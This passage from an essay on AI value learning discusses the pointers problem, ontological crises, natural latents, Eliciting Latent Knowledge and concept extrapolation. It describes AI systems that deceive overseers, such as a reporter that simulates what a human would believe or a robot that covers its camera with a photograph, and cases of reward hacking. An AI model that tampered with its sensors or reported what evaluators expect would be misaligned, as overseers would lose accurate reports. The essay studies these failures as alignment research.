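| No genocide | Nothing unusual | −10 | 0 |
| Hidden genocide | Nothing unusual | −10 | −1,000 |
| Reported genocide | Mass graves on the news | −950 | −1,000 |

A learner that treated her estimates as her preferences would conclude that keeping a genocide out of the news is worth 940 and that preventing a hidden one is worth nothing. The cleaning robot that pushes dirt under the sofa exploits the same gap between an estimate and the truth. However, the last column of the table relies on "genocide" referring to something definite in each world, whoever describes it. As Wentworth points out, we can call the learner's conclusion a mistake only if the pointer already has a referent.

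Watching her behaviour wouldn't close the gap. For every observation o and action a, define

v(o, a) = E[u(Λ) | o, a].

Someone who cared only about v, and so only about what she sees and does, would make the same choices as someone who cared about Λ. We also can't learn from her choices how much she cares about people whose lives she never affects. If her utility is a sum with one term per person, and a decision affects only the third person, she can compare the third term under each option and ignore the others. So she may care about a stranger in Mumbai without ever having had a reason to think about him.

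One remedy is to ask her to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. She would presumably rank "hide the evidence" low. But she can't foresee everything an action would lead to, and her model may predict some of it wrongly. Some actions may not fit into her model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

If the learner plans with the person's world model, it inherits her false predictions, but if it plans with its own, the variables her utility depends on may be undefined.

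### Depression and ancestors

Demski separates this mismatch from several problems that people discuss under the same name. One is that nobody can inspect a whole world, so a plan may look good in every respect that a person checks and be terrible elsewhere. Even a perfect model of her judgments would approve such a plan, so someone has to define what it would mean for her to judge better than she can. Another problem is how to make a machine aim to serve people's preferences before it knows what they are. He also lists the problem of telling preferences from mistakes, as with the housekeeper who never dusts, and the risk that a machine will make people's preferences easier to satisfy by changing them. A machine could avoid that risk by serving only the preferences a person has now, but it would then change course whenever those preferences changed.

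A learner that solved all of these problems could still lack the person's concepts. Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and so on, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models the symptoms and their links in detail but has no variable for depression, and people ask it to get rid of depression. It would go badly wrong if it tried to convince them that depression was gone.

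Statisticians have long worried about treating latent variables as real. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 warning that when investigators say verbal ability is whatever certain tests have in common, they have only found a shorthand for the correlations between the tests. Everitt still thought latent variables could be useful to a scientist with a theory about what they stand for. A person who wants to be free of depression has something like a theory of what depression is, and her preference depends on that theory.

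Demski's own suggestion starts from the way people defer to experts. Someone who thinks of depression as a single condition can still believe that a good psychiatrist judges it better than she does, even if the psychiatrist thinks in terms of linked symptoms. She needs to believe that the psychiatrist's estimates track the truth about her condition. Agreement with her own estimates would be a worse target for an AI, because the AI could achieve it by fooling her. Demski wants an AI to use models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about. This works only where people can sensibly judge which models do that.

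Ghosts test the suggestion harder. One reader of *The Pointers Problem* saw no crisis in them: "if ghosts exist, I want them to be happy" remains a perfectly good preference when there are none. Demski answered with a person who justifies nearly all her values by the need to please her ancestors, whose ghosts she believes are still around. When she learns that they aren't, she might react in any of four ways:

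- She gives up the values that rested on pleasing her ancestors and keeps the few that didn't.
- She keeps all her values and stops basing them on her ancestors.
- She keeps them all and reinterprets "pleasing the ancestors" more abstractly, without supposing that anyone is there to be pleased.
- She keeps most of them and revises those that ancestor worship had distorted.

If she cleaned the house to please her grandmother's ghost, her robot should stop cleaning under the first reaction and carry on under the second. Her earlier choices don't show which reaction she would have, because she made them all while she believed in ghosts. One could try to predict her reaction, but she may not trust it herself. Demski concludes that designers shouldn't impose an answer, and that an AI should learn how people think such changes should go.

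Wentworth agrees that no obviously correct rule covers the cases where a variable has no referent. He is more hopeful about a general method for the rest, which would find correspondences where they exist and report an error where they don't. He expects few errors in practice. Such a method would be valuable because a robot that reports that it can't find what we mean is much safer than one that silently substitutes something else.

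Demski also objects to adopting a person's preferences without her beliefs. Suppose an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, and the person it serves has no reason to trust that belief. The AI could then make plans that she rightly distrusts, even if it has her utility function exactly right. Demski wants the AI to start from the assumptions people would endorse on reflection, rather than from their everyday beliefs, which he considers badly irrational.

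### Finding a concept and aiming at it

A commenter named Richard thought that ordinary language might solve most of this. An advanced AI will probably understand what people mean by their words, so people can find the matching variables in its model by describing what they want in English. He saw building a training signal that makes the AI care about those variables as a separate task, and proposed calling it the motivation problem. He imagined talking with an alien at length until both sides agree on what human happiness is, even though the alien might still not care about it.

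Wentworth replied that it isn't enough for the right variables to exist somewhere in the AI. Suppose engineers train an AI to maximise how often someone presses a button, and she promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may understand her perfectly and still hand over a design with side effects that she won't notice until she has pressed the button. To reward the AI for doing what she means, the engineers have to identify which of its variables represent that meaning, or specify it another way. He accepts that getting an AI to follow a specification is a further task, and he treats the pointers problem as part of writing the specification.

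Richard's distinction is useful because the ghosts and the fusion generator call for different work. Nobody can build a signal for the ghosts, since that variable has no referent, but the generator has a referent and lacks only a signal. His argument from language needs more support, though. Another commenter pointed out that an AI might use the phrase "fusion power generator" for a concept that covers only efficient fusion, while a person's concept includes safety precautions. Whether today's language models share people's concepts is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure it.

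One commenter took the more radical view that there is no unique thing to point to, because human preferences exist only within some model of the human, and there are many such models. The commenter compared these models to fractions that approximate pi, where 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is much more accurate, but neither is the *true* fraction for pi. Likewise, one might describe a person as wanting a clean house, as wanting approval, or as a collection of habits, depending on how much detail one needs. If so, the most an AI could do is model people in some reasonable way and satisfy the preferences in that model.

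Wentworth agreed that one can describe the same body as wanting different things at different levels, but denied that this makes "human values" ambiguous. If he writes a utility function into a robot, an observer could also ascribe other goals to its circuits or subsystems, yet "the utility function I wrote into the robot" still refers to one thing. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the robot's function is code that somebody deliberately wrote, and nobody has found such code in a person. He argued more convincingly that having several sets of preferences wouldn't remove the problem, because each set would still depend on variables in the person's model and would therefore need a translation.

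### From four cells to five

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already proposed a method of translation for an agent that replaces its own model. His motivating case is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, so the goal has nothing to refer to. The agent could avoid this by having goals about its sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects that option because the readings are only a proxy for what the builders want, and the agent might manipulate them.

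He works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a table T gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a further table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The translation φ runs from the *new* states to the *old* ones. It gives, for every new state s, a probability φ(t | s) for each old state t. The new state's utility is then the average

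U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t).

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction. If the agent takes a state of the new model, translates it into the old model with φ, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back with ψ, the result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. In symbols, ψT₀φ should be close to T₁ for every action. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and the two models should agree about sensor readings. A program adjusts φ and ψ to minimise the total disagreement, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a penalty that grows when one distribution gives a low probability to something that is likely under the other.

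In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the program, with one extra column for an agent that gains a point for every cell further to the right.

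| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each cell to the right adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

This gives the intuitive answer for both goals, but the translation is rougher than the utilities suggest. An agent that steps right from the middle cell always reaches cell 4. De Blanc's matrices imply that an agent predicting this step through the old model would give cell 4 a probability of only 36 per cent (0.503 × 0.715) and the right end about 50 per cent. The method returns the best map it can find, even if the match is poor.

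Suppose the old model of the woman with the ancestors has two states, "ancestors pleased" and "ancestors displeased", which look the same to her senses. Lighting incense leads to "pleased" from either state, and doing nothing leaves the state unchanged. Her new model has a single state, because there are no ancestors. If p is the share of that state that φ assigns to "pleased", the disagreement is −3 log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 3/4. With a utility of 1 for pleased ancestors and 0 otherwise, the new world is worth 0.75 whether or not she lights incense. The method therefore drops her preference, which is one of Demski's four reactions, without indicating that there was a choice to make.

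De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It is too slow for large models, it can get stuck on maps that are only locally optimal, and it requires the old and new models to use the same sensors and actions. Much of the grounding comes from that last requirement. The agent can match the right ends of the two corridors because "step right" and "I see the right end" mean the same in both models. A person and a robot have far fewer sensors and actions in common.

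A review of *The Pointers Problem* notes that the problem is close to de Blanc's, and sketches a version for a person who is still learning about the world. Her starting model lists the states her preferences are about and leaves open much of how those states behave. Every hypothesis she might come to believe includes a map ι from its own states to the states on her list, and the reward of a state s is r(ι(s)). Her preferences are therefore defined under every hypothesis, but she can never adopt one that doesn't fit the list.

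The review also considers a puzzle raised by Demski's point about beliefs. An AI that uses both a person's preferences and her starting assumptions seems unable to do better than she does. The reviewer answers that the AI has different sensors and actions, including access to a computer that lets it consider more hypotheses.

### When a translation must exist

Instead of searching for the best map, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a good one has to exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The agents agree about where one part ends and the other begins, but they may explain the connection between the parts by completely different latent variables. Each agent's variable Λ must satisfy a condition called *mediation*. Once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂:

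P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice's variable is also *redundant* if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. By the theorem, Alice can compute her variable from any variable Bob might use if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof has two directions. If Alice can determine her variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, it is information that the two parts share. By mediation, everything they share passes through Bob's variable, so his variable determines hers. Conversely, if Alice is guaranteed that Bob's variable determines hers whichever mediating variable he uses, the guarantee must hold when he uses X₁, which trivially satisfies mediation, and when he uses X₂. Each part must therefore determine her variable by itself.

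Suppose a house's kitchen and bathroom are both spotless on days the cleaner comes and both dirty on other days, and nothing else connects the two rooms. Then "the cleaner came today" is a natural latent, because anyone can tell it from either room and it explains everything the rooms have in common. If the owner uses this variable and a robot uses one that also records the weather, the owner's variable is still a function of the robot's. But a kitchen stain that leaves no trace in the bathroom isn't redundant across the rooms, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

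Exact natural latents are rare, and the theorem allows for error. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch lacks 0.058 bits of information about the first majority. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias lacks at most about 0.12 bits of that information.

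Wentworth and Lorell's standard example, temperature, is encouraging for de Blanc's agent. In a gas at equilibrium, you can infer the temperature from any sizeable chunk, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common. If a new theory predicts the chunks equally well and explains how they are connected, temperature should be a function of the theory's variables, even if the theory has no atoms. A genocide might also qualify, because you can infer it from either mass graves or census records. The viewer's pictures contained neither graves nor records, but an AI with a wider view could still have a variable for what she meant. The happiness of ghosts fails the redundancy test because you can't infer it from any part of the world, so the theorem rightly gives no translation for it.

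A natural latent may not exist for a given pair of observations, and people may care about things that aren't natural latents of anything. The person's own variable must also satisfy both conditions, but "clean" as people use it probably doesn't explain everything that two rooms in a house share, such as the furnisher's taste. The two models must agree about X₁ and X₂, which is a strong assumption if the robot predicts much better than its owner. Even when the theorem applies, it shows that a function from the robot's variables to the person's exists but doesn't identify that function.

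### Translator or simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, tries to find that function by training. It considers a model that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions, together with a planner that picks actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The predictor has to represent the tampering to predict the image, so it may in some sense hold information that the image doesn't reveal.

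Suppose a cleaning robot can hang a photograph of a spotless kitchen in front of its lens. Engineers train a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the floor clean?" They reward the answers they believe are correct. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Center's call for solutions, describes two reporters this training could produce. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's variables for the floor and reports what they imply. A *human simulator* works out what the camera will show and reports what a person would conclude from it. The two reporters give the same answer when the lens is unobstructed. When the photograph hides a dirty floor, the direct translator reports that the floor is dirty, while the human simulator reports that it is clean.

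One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, because a human simulator was expected to ignore most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample. Suppose a person who saw the photograph would be 95 per cent confident that the floor was clean. The reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and answer "dirty" in 5 per cent of such cases. Its answers would then vary with the state but have no connection with the floor. Training might well favour this reporter over the direct translator if simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating the predictor's variables.

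Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the contrast in theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model. A sufficiently capable agent with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding correct answers might encourage honesty, but an evaluator can only reward answers it believes are correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, such as approving greasy floors because they shine, every agent that performs optimally on the training objective reproduces those mistakes.

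Perfect feedback in training isn't enough to ensure that an agent learns the intended goal either. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and the training method doesn't favour one agent over another that performs equally well. Then the method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of pursuing the intended goal. As with the CoinRun agents, both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so rewards for behaviour can't distinguish between them.

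The theorem rules out certainty but gives no probability of failure. It doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internals or favour honest agents on some other basis. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that internal signals in language models can show whether a claim is true even when the text is misleading. It proposes to vary the quality of oversight during training, tell the model how good the oversight is, and then ask in deployment for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This gives the model examples of how answers should change as oversight improves. But none of those examples includes an ideal evaluator, and a model that had learned to satisfy a very careful but fallible person would fit them just as well.

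Friedl and colleagues assume throughout that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and they admit that the problem is hard even to define otherwise. An honest robot could tell its owner that the floor behind the photograph is dirty. But if she asked whether her ancestors were displeased about the dirt, neither "yes" nor "no" would express anything the robot believes.

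## What should a learner do when a concept stops fitting the world?

When a concept stops fitting the world, a learner should work out the different ways its old goal could carry over, and avoid committing fully to one until it knows which ones people would accept. This is roughly what Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman recommend. De Blanc's method of translating between models returns one best map even when several would do equally well, and those are the cases that mostly interest Armstrong and Gorman.

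Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use the example of death in *Concept Extrapolation*. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because anyone whose heart stopped also became permanently unresponsive, and their brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. People now generally define death by the brain, and they would have to revise that definition too if somebody found a way to repair dead brains.

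*Model splintering* occurs when conditions change so much that a concept is no longer valid. If a goal depended on the concept, the goal becomes invalid too, which is called *value splintering*. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. It is called *value extrapolation* when the concept is a value, a preference, a reward function or a goal.

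A cleaning robot could face this problem if its owner covered a wall with living moss. In every room the robot had seen before, soil indoors was dirt that the owner wanted removed. But she bought the soil in the moss wall and wants to keep it there.

Splintering can start with the world, as it did with the moss, or with the learner's model, when the learner begins to distinguish things it used to treat as one. The second kind is harder to prevent, because an engineer can keep a robot out of strange houses but can't easily stop a capable learner from improving its model. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview from 2022, Armstrong puts all such cases on a continuum, from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a change in basic physics, after which it may be unclear what to do. Some concepts also have more than one successor. The everyday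 idea of temperature led both to the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and to the study of how hot things feel.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong describes a model as M = (F, E, Q). F is the set of features the model uses. E is the set of environments in which the model is supposed to work, written as combinations of feature values. Q is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. In the ideal gas model, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, E covers ordinary conditions, and Q predicts the pressure from the other three features.

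A refined model M\* = (F\*, E\*, Q\*) covers at least the same environments as the old one and improves on it by some standard, such as accuracy. It may draw finer distinctions. For example, if the new gas model includes molecule size, "a litre of gas" at a given temperature and pressure becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. A function q maps each new description back to the old one.

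The learner now has to express its old reward R in the new features. A new reward R\* is a *refactoring* of R if

R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*))

for every new environment e\* that has an old counterpart q(e\*). The equation puts no limit on R\* anywhere else. A goal of keeping the pressure low carries over to the new gas model in the obvious way, so the learner has only re-expressed it. The reward splinters when it has several natural refactorings and they disagree about situations that the old model didn't cover.

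Armstrong works this out with an example he took from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory produces *rubes*, which are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night, and *bleggs*, which are blue, furry eggs that glow. A supervisor who pays attention only to colour gives a robot 1 point for each rube and nothing for a blegg. The robot notices all four features. Let each feature be 1 if the object has the rube's version of it and 0 if not. Then any reward of the form

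α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

gives a rube 1 and a blegg 0, and so fits everything the supervisor has said. The weights can even be negative. One of Armstrong's examples has 1 for cube, 0.5 each for smooth and dark, and −1 for red.

| Object | Reward for red | Reward for cubes | Armstrong's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furry, dark cube | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
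| Red, furry, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |

As long as the factory makes only rubes and bleggs, the choice of weights doesn't matter, even in bad light. If the robot can see only that an object is red, it can use Q to infer that the object is also a smooth, dark cube, and even the mixture that penalises red gives the object 1 point. New features alone therefore don't splinter a reward. The trouble starts when the features stop occurring together. A robot that maximised the mixture could then double its score by painting the rubes blue.

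The definition needs the word "natural". Without it, every refinement would splinter every reward, because a learner could always consider a rule such as "count red objects, except the one that arrived last Tuesday". Armstrong asks for refactorings that are simple to state and admits that this is vague. This requirement also has the same weakness as his penalty on complicated definitions, since what counts as simple depends on the language.

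A learner can miss a splintering because of the order in which it discovers things. For example, a robot that at first sees only colour might move from a factory where all red things are cubes into the wider world, and continue to count red things. Later it gets a better camera and notices shape. The supervisor's original answers never separated red from cubic, but the robot sees no ambiguity because its latest rule is clearly about red. Armstrong therefore wants the learner to check each new model against the original training data, because its later interpretations may rest on a distinction that nobody made for it.

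### A preference for natural soap

The word "natural" covers several properties that can easily occur separately. Someone might prefer natural soap because the natural soaps she knows are good for her skin, follow a traditional recipe and don't pollute rivers. Then a company sells a soap made by engineered yeast. It is as gentle as the old kind and pollutes less, but the method is new. Whether this soap is natural has no clear answer, and learning more about its chemistry wouldn't provide one.

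A learner can still apply her preference to the new soap, because the word's connotations can apply where the word itself doesn't. It can find out whether the soap irritates skin and what it does to rivers. If health, tradition and low pollution each account for a third of what she liked, the yeast soap has two thirds of it, but if she cares only about tradition, the soap is worth nothing to her. Her purchases don't reveal those weights, for the same reason that the supervisor's answers didn't reveal the weights for rubes.

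Splitting a concept into several is fairly harmless when people use it only for description, but when the concept is a goal, the split determines what gets pursued. Armstrong discusses people with a form of amnesia that prevents them from forming new memories. A psychologist might decide that happiness without continuity of memory needs a separate name. If an AI whose goal is happiness makes the same decision, it may start sacrificing these people's happiness to other goals.

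People have extended some values without much advance planning. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong's favourite example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which goes beyond, and partly against, what the writers of the Declaration of Independence intended. He also thinks that if we started again from people's many conflicting feelings about fairness, we might not arrive at anything like legal equality. So even a good extension of a value may not be the only one, and asking people more about what they already think may not settle which to choose.

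### When to stop and ask

Splintering matters most when the candidates conflict. If a robot doesn't know whether "clean" means free of dirt or free of clutter and has all day, it can scrub the floor and put the toys away. Armstrong gives each candidate r a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r) − c(r)),

where d(r) measures how badly the candidate fits the labelled examples and c(r) how complicated it is. He writes m(r) for the most the learner could expect to achieve if it pursued r alone, and measures the conflict by

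Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r).

The first part is the weighted total the learner would get if it could pursue each candidate separately. The second is the best it can do on the weighted mixture. Suppose the two candidates for "clean" each have a weight of 0.5 and a maximum of 1. With a whole day, the robot can reach the maximum on both, so the conflict is 1 − 1 = 0. If it only has time to scrub everything or tidy everything, the best it can do on the mixture is 0.5, so the conflict is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

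Above some threshold, the learner can ask people which candidate they meant, choosing the question that best separates the candidates it can't satisfy together. Otherwise it can act cautiously. One cautious rule includes log Q(e) in the reward, which penalises situations that would have been unlikely in training. If 99 per cent of the training rooms had a living houseplant, a room without one would lose about 4.6 points, so the robot would have a reason not to throw the plant out. But this rule doesn't distinguish features that matter from features that were merely common in training. Armstrong imagines a self-driving car that learned from airport trips in which the car was always yellow and the passengers always survived, so the data give it no reason to value their survival over the paint.

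Asking people also has limits, because a learner that can predict their answers can affect what it is told by choosing the question. "Is this playroom dirty?" and "Would you show this playroom to a guest?" could get different answers about the same toys, and the robot would know that before asking. Armstrong suggests training the learner on examples of honest and manipulative questions, though he expects a sufficiently capable learner to get around those examples too. In the interview, he calls asking a person a practical stopgap for current systems. He considers getting the right candidate onto the list a bigger challenge.

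### Happy humans, or videos of them

*Value extrapolation partially resolves symbol grounding* applies these ideas to an AI trained on videos of happy humans. The reward could refer to happy humans or to videos of happy humans. The second interpretation fits the training data perfectly, so an AI that kept only the best-fitting interpretation would fill the world with videos. The proposal is to keep both interpretations and give each diminishing returns, so that the millionth video adds much less reward than the first. The AI might still make an enormous number of videos, but it would also make people happy.

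How well this protects people depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose the AI has a budget of 1 and spends h on humans and the rest on videos. Each unit of budget yields 100 times as much reward when spent on videos, so R1 = h and R2 = 100(1 − h).

| What the AI maximises | Share spent on humans | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 + R2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| √R1 + √R2 | about 1% | 0.01 | 99 |
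| log R1 + log R2 | 50% | 0.5 | 50 |

With a plain sum, moving money from humans to videos always increases the total, so humans get nothing. With square roots, the AI maximises √h + 10√(1 − h), where h is the share spent on humans. Marginal returns are equal when 1/√h = 10/√(1 − h), which gives h = 1/101. With logarithms, the price of videos only adds a constant, because log(100(1 − h)) = log 100 + log(1 − h). The constant doesn't affect the best choice, so humans would get half even if videos were a million times cheaper.

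Armstrong's measure of conflict performs poorly here because the video reward is on a much larger scale. With weights of 0.5, pursuing each candidate separately gives 0.5 + 50 = 50.5, and the best mixture gives 50. The apparent loss is about 1 per cent, even though humans get nothing. Rescaling both rewards to a maximum of 1 raises the loss to 50 per cent.

The logarithm is less safe than the table suggests, because it depends on where each reward's zero is set. If both rewards start from 1 instead of 0, the AI maximises log(1 + h) + log(1 + 100(1 − h)), and the share for humans falls from 50 to 0.5 per cent. Comparisons of photographs don't determine the zero point, so somebody has to decide what counts as zero human happiness before the rule protects anyone.

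A reader of the proposal warned that it might not scale because of effects like Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that it dominates every calculation, however unlikely it is. Taking logarithms limits the effect of promises, since multiplying a candidate's reward by a billion only adds a constant. But the logarithm falls without limit as a reward approaches zero, so someone who could credibly threaten to destroy every video might extract almost anything from the AI, including what it had set aside for humans.

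### A million candidates

An example with only two candidates makes the problem look easier than it is. Another reader objected that a detailed model of the world would contain exponentially many candidates, and that the weight on happy humans would be exponentially small. If the AI maximises the weighted sum of logarithms, each candidate's share of the spending equals its weight. Twenty yes-or-no features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If each were a separate candidate with equal weight, the right one would get less than a millionth of the budget.

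The reply was that many of the million candidates might involve human happiness and differ only in details, so their shares of the budget would add up. If only two of the twenty features matter, a quarter of the candidates have both right, and a quarter of the budget goes to something that makes people happy. The objector answered that this works only if the extra features are irrelevant. If ten of the twenty matter, only 1 in 1,024 candidates has all ten right. Irrelevant features also cause problems, because they spread the training data more thinly over the possibilities and leave room for more alternatives.

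Armstrong would reject the equal weights. He told AXRP that for an AI with a good model of the world, happy humans are a fairly simple explanation of the videos, ranking below the videos themselves but far above stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He strongly believed this but said he hadn't proved it. Most of the dispute depends on whether he is right. If he is, a learner that favours simple explanations gives happy humans a substantial weight, and the million combinations hardly matter. But the objection still holds if the learner's model has no simple description of people.

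The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a more awkward kind of candidate. He wants his bank balance to be high. One candidate is that he always wants this. Another is that he wants a high balance until the blockchain, the record of Bitcoin transactions that grows almost every day, reaches a certain length, and a low balance afterwards. All the evidence so far fits both, because the blockchain has not yet reached that length. Once it does, the candidates become direct opposites, and diminishing returns can't produce a compromise because any change that satisfies one more satisfies the other less. Armstrong agrees that directly opposed goals combine badly. An AI could satisfy a wish for human happiness along with a wish for paperclips, but not along with a wish for suffering.

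Armstrong would treat such reversals as we treat strange predictions in science. For every candidate that reverses its goal tomorrow for no reason, there is another that cares twice as much tomorrow, and neither deserves special attention. Filan pointed out that averaging a goal with its opposite gives zero. If the ordinary goal has strength 1, adding the reversed version (−1) and the doubled version (2) gives an average of about 0.67, so the goal survives, but the result depends on which odd candidates are included. Armstrong then appealed to other evidence about people, which is that their values hardly ever reverse like this and that they would say they don't want them to. That seems right, but it is another normative assumption of the kind that he and Mindermann showed a learner can't get from behaviour alone.

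One reader thought the proposal was really an argument that AI designers needn't solve grounding. The criticism is fair if grounding means what Harnad meant, since the proposal doesn't explain how a variable comes to stand for human happiness. R1 can appear on the list only if the AI's model already contains something that corresponds to people and their happiness. The proposal does offer a way to act without knowing which well-grounded variable people had in mind, which would be useful to a robot's owner, but someone would still have to show that the right candidate gets onto the list.

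### Training classifiers to disagree

Ordinary training produces one candidate, usually the simplest. Franklin and colleagues mention a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but turned out to detect the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Such a classifier is least useful for untreated patients, who need it most.

Two groups published similar remedies in the same month of 2022. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train one neural network with several outputs, called heads, each of which has to classify the labelled pictures correctly. They also give the network unlabelled pictures in which features that always occurred together in the labelled pictures occur separately. Training reduces the mutual information between the heads' answers on these unlabelled pictures, which pushes the answers towards statistical independence. If the labelled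 pictures showed only black cats and white dogs, the unlabelled set would include white cats and black dogs. One head could then classify by colour and the other by animal. If all four kinds are equally common, the mutual information between these two heads' answers is 0 bits.

Rewarding disagreement alone would work less well, because a head could give the opposite answer to the colour head on every unlabelled picture and still rely only on colour. Those two heads would share a full bit of information, so the penalty on mutual information rules them out. Afterwards, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the researchers keep the head that gets the most right.

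Lee and colleagues tested the method, DivDis, on photographs of birds. In the labelled set, waterbirds always appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land. The test set also contained the other combinations, and the researchers measured the classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

| Method, with two heads or two networks | Accuracy on the worst combination |
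|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The same, keeping the better one after labelling | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The middle row supports Armstrong's view about which part of the problem is harder. Very few labels are enough to choose between two networks if one has learned to rely on the bird, but labels barely help if both have learned to rely on the background. DivDis with four labels outperformed two other methods that used 128.

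DivDis did less well on a standard test with photographs of celebrities' faces, where the misleading feature was only partly reliable in training. It got 55.0 per cent of the worst group right. An earlier method got 81.1 per cent right when researchers tuned it using labels showing each face's group, but only 40.6 per cent when they tuned it using average accuracy.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. The first learns normally. The second has to fit the same labelled pictures but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on a set of unlabelled ones. For two possible answers, the penalty is

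−log(p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the networks give to each answer. The expression in brackets is the chance that the networks would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both networks are 90 per cent confident that an animal is a cat, the penalty is 1.71. If the second is 90 per cent confident that it is a dog, the penalty falls to 0.20.

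Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Two features predict the label equally well in training, the first network uses one of them, and the unlabelled set consists of combinations of the features that never occurred in training. The best second network then uses the other feature. In experiments with their method, D-BAT, they reported results for whichever of the two networks was more accurate on validation data.

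| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled pictures from the test setting | D-BAT, unlabelled pictures from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, each shown beside a misleading digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours, at a hospital not seen in training | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Household items, photographed instead of drawn | 50.4–51.7% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

They also coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the digit perfectly in training and was random in the test. Accuracy rose from 12.3 to 90.2 per cent. DivDis reached 90.4 per cent on the tumours. Accuracy on the household items hardly improved, perhaps because no single misleading feature caused the errors there.

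Both methods rely on the unlabelled pictures to determine which candidates appear. Armstrong told AXRP how his team came to see this. They labelled a picture "zero" if it showed a zero above a zero, and "one" if it showed a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is also a feature that could separate the two labels. If the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one, the useful split is between top and bottom, but if they include digits whose left and right halves don't match, it is between left and right. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a poor choice of pictures can also let the second network disagree with the first without learning a different useful feature. If the new pictures come from a different camera, the network may learn to recognise the camera and change its answers only on those pictures. An engineer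 who wants the cleaning robot to separate dirt from clutter therefore needs pictures of rooms where the two differ, taken in much the same way as the training pictures, though most of them don't need labels.

### Going back for the coin

Aligned AI, Armstrong and Gorman's company, built a benchmark that tests whether an AI confuses happiness with signs of it. In the training images, smiling faces have "happy" written on them and the others have "sad". In later images the expression and the word may conflict, and the AI has to produce both interpretations. The company then applied its method, ACE, to CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

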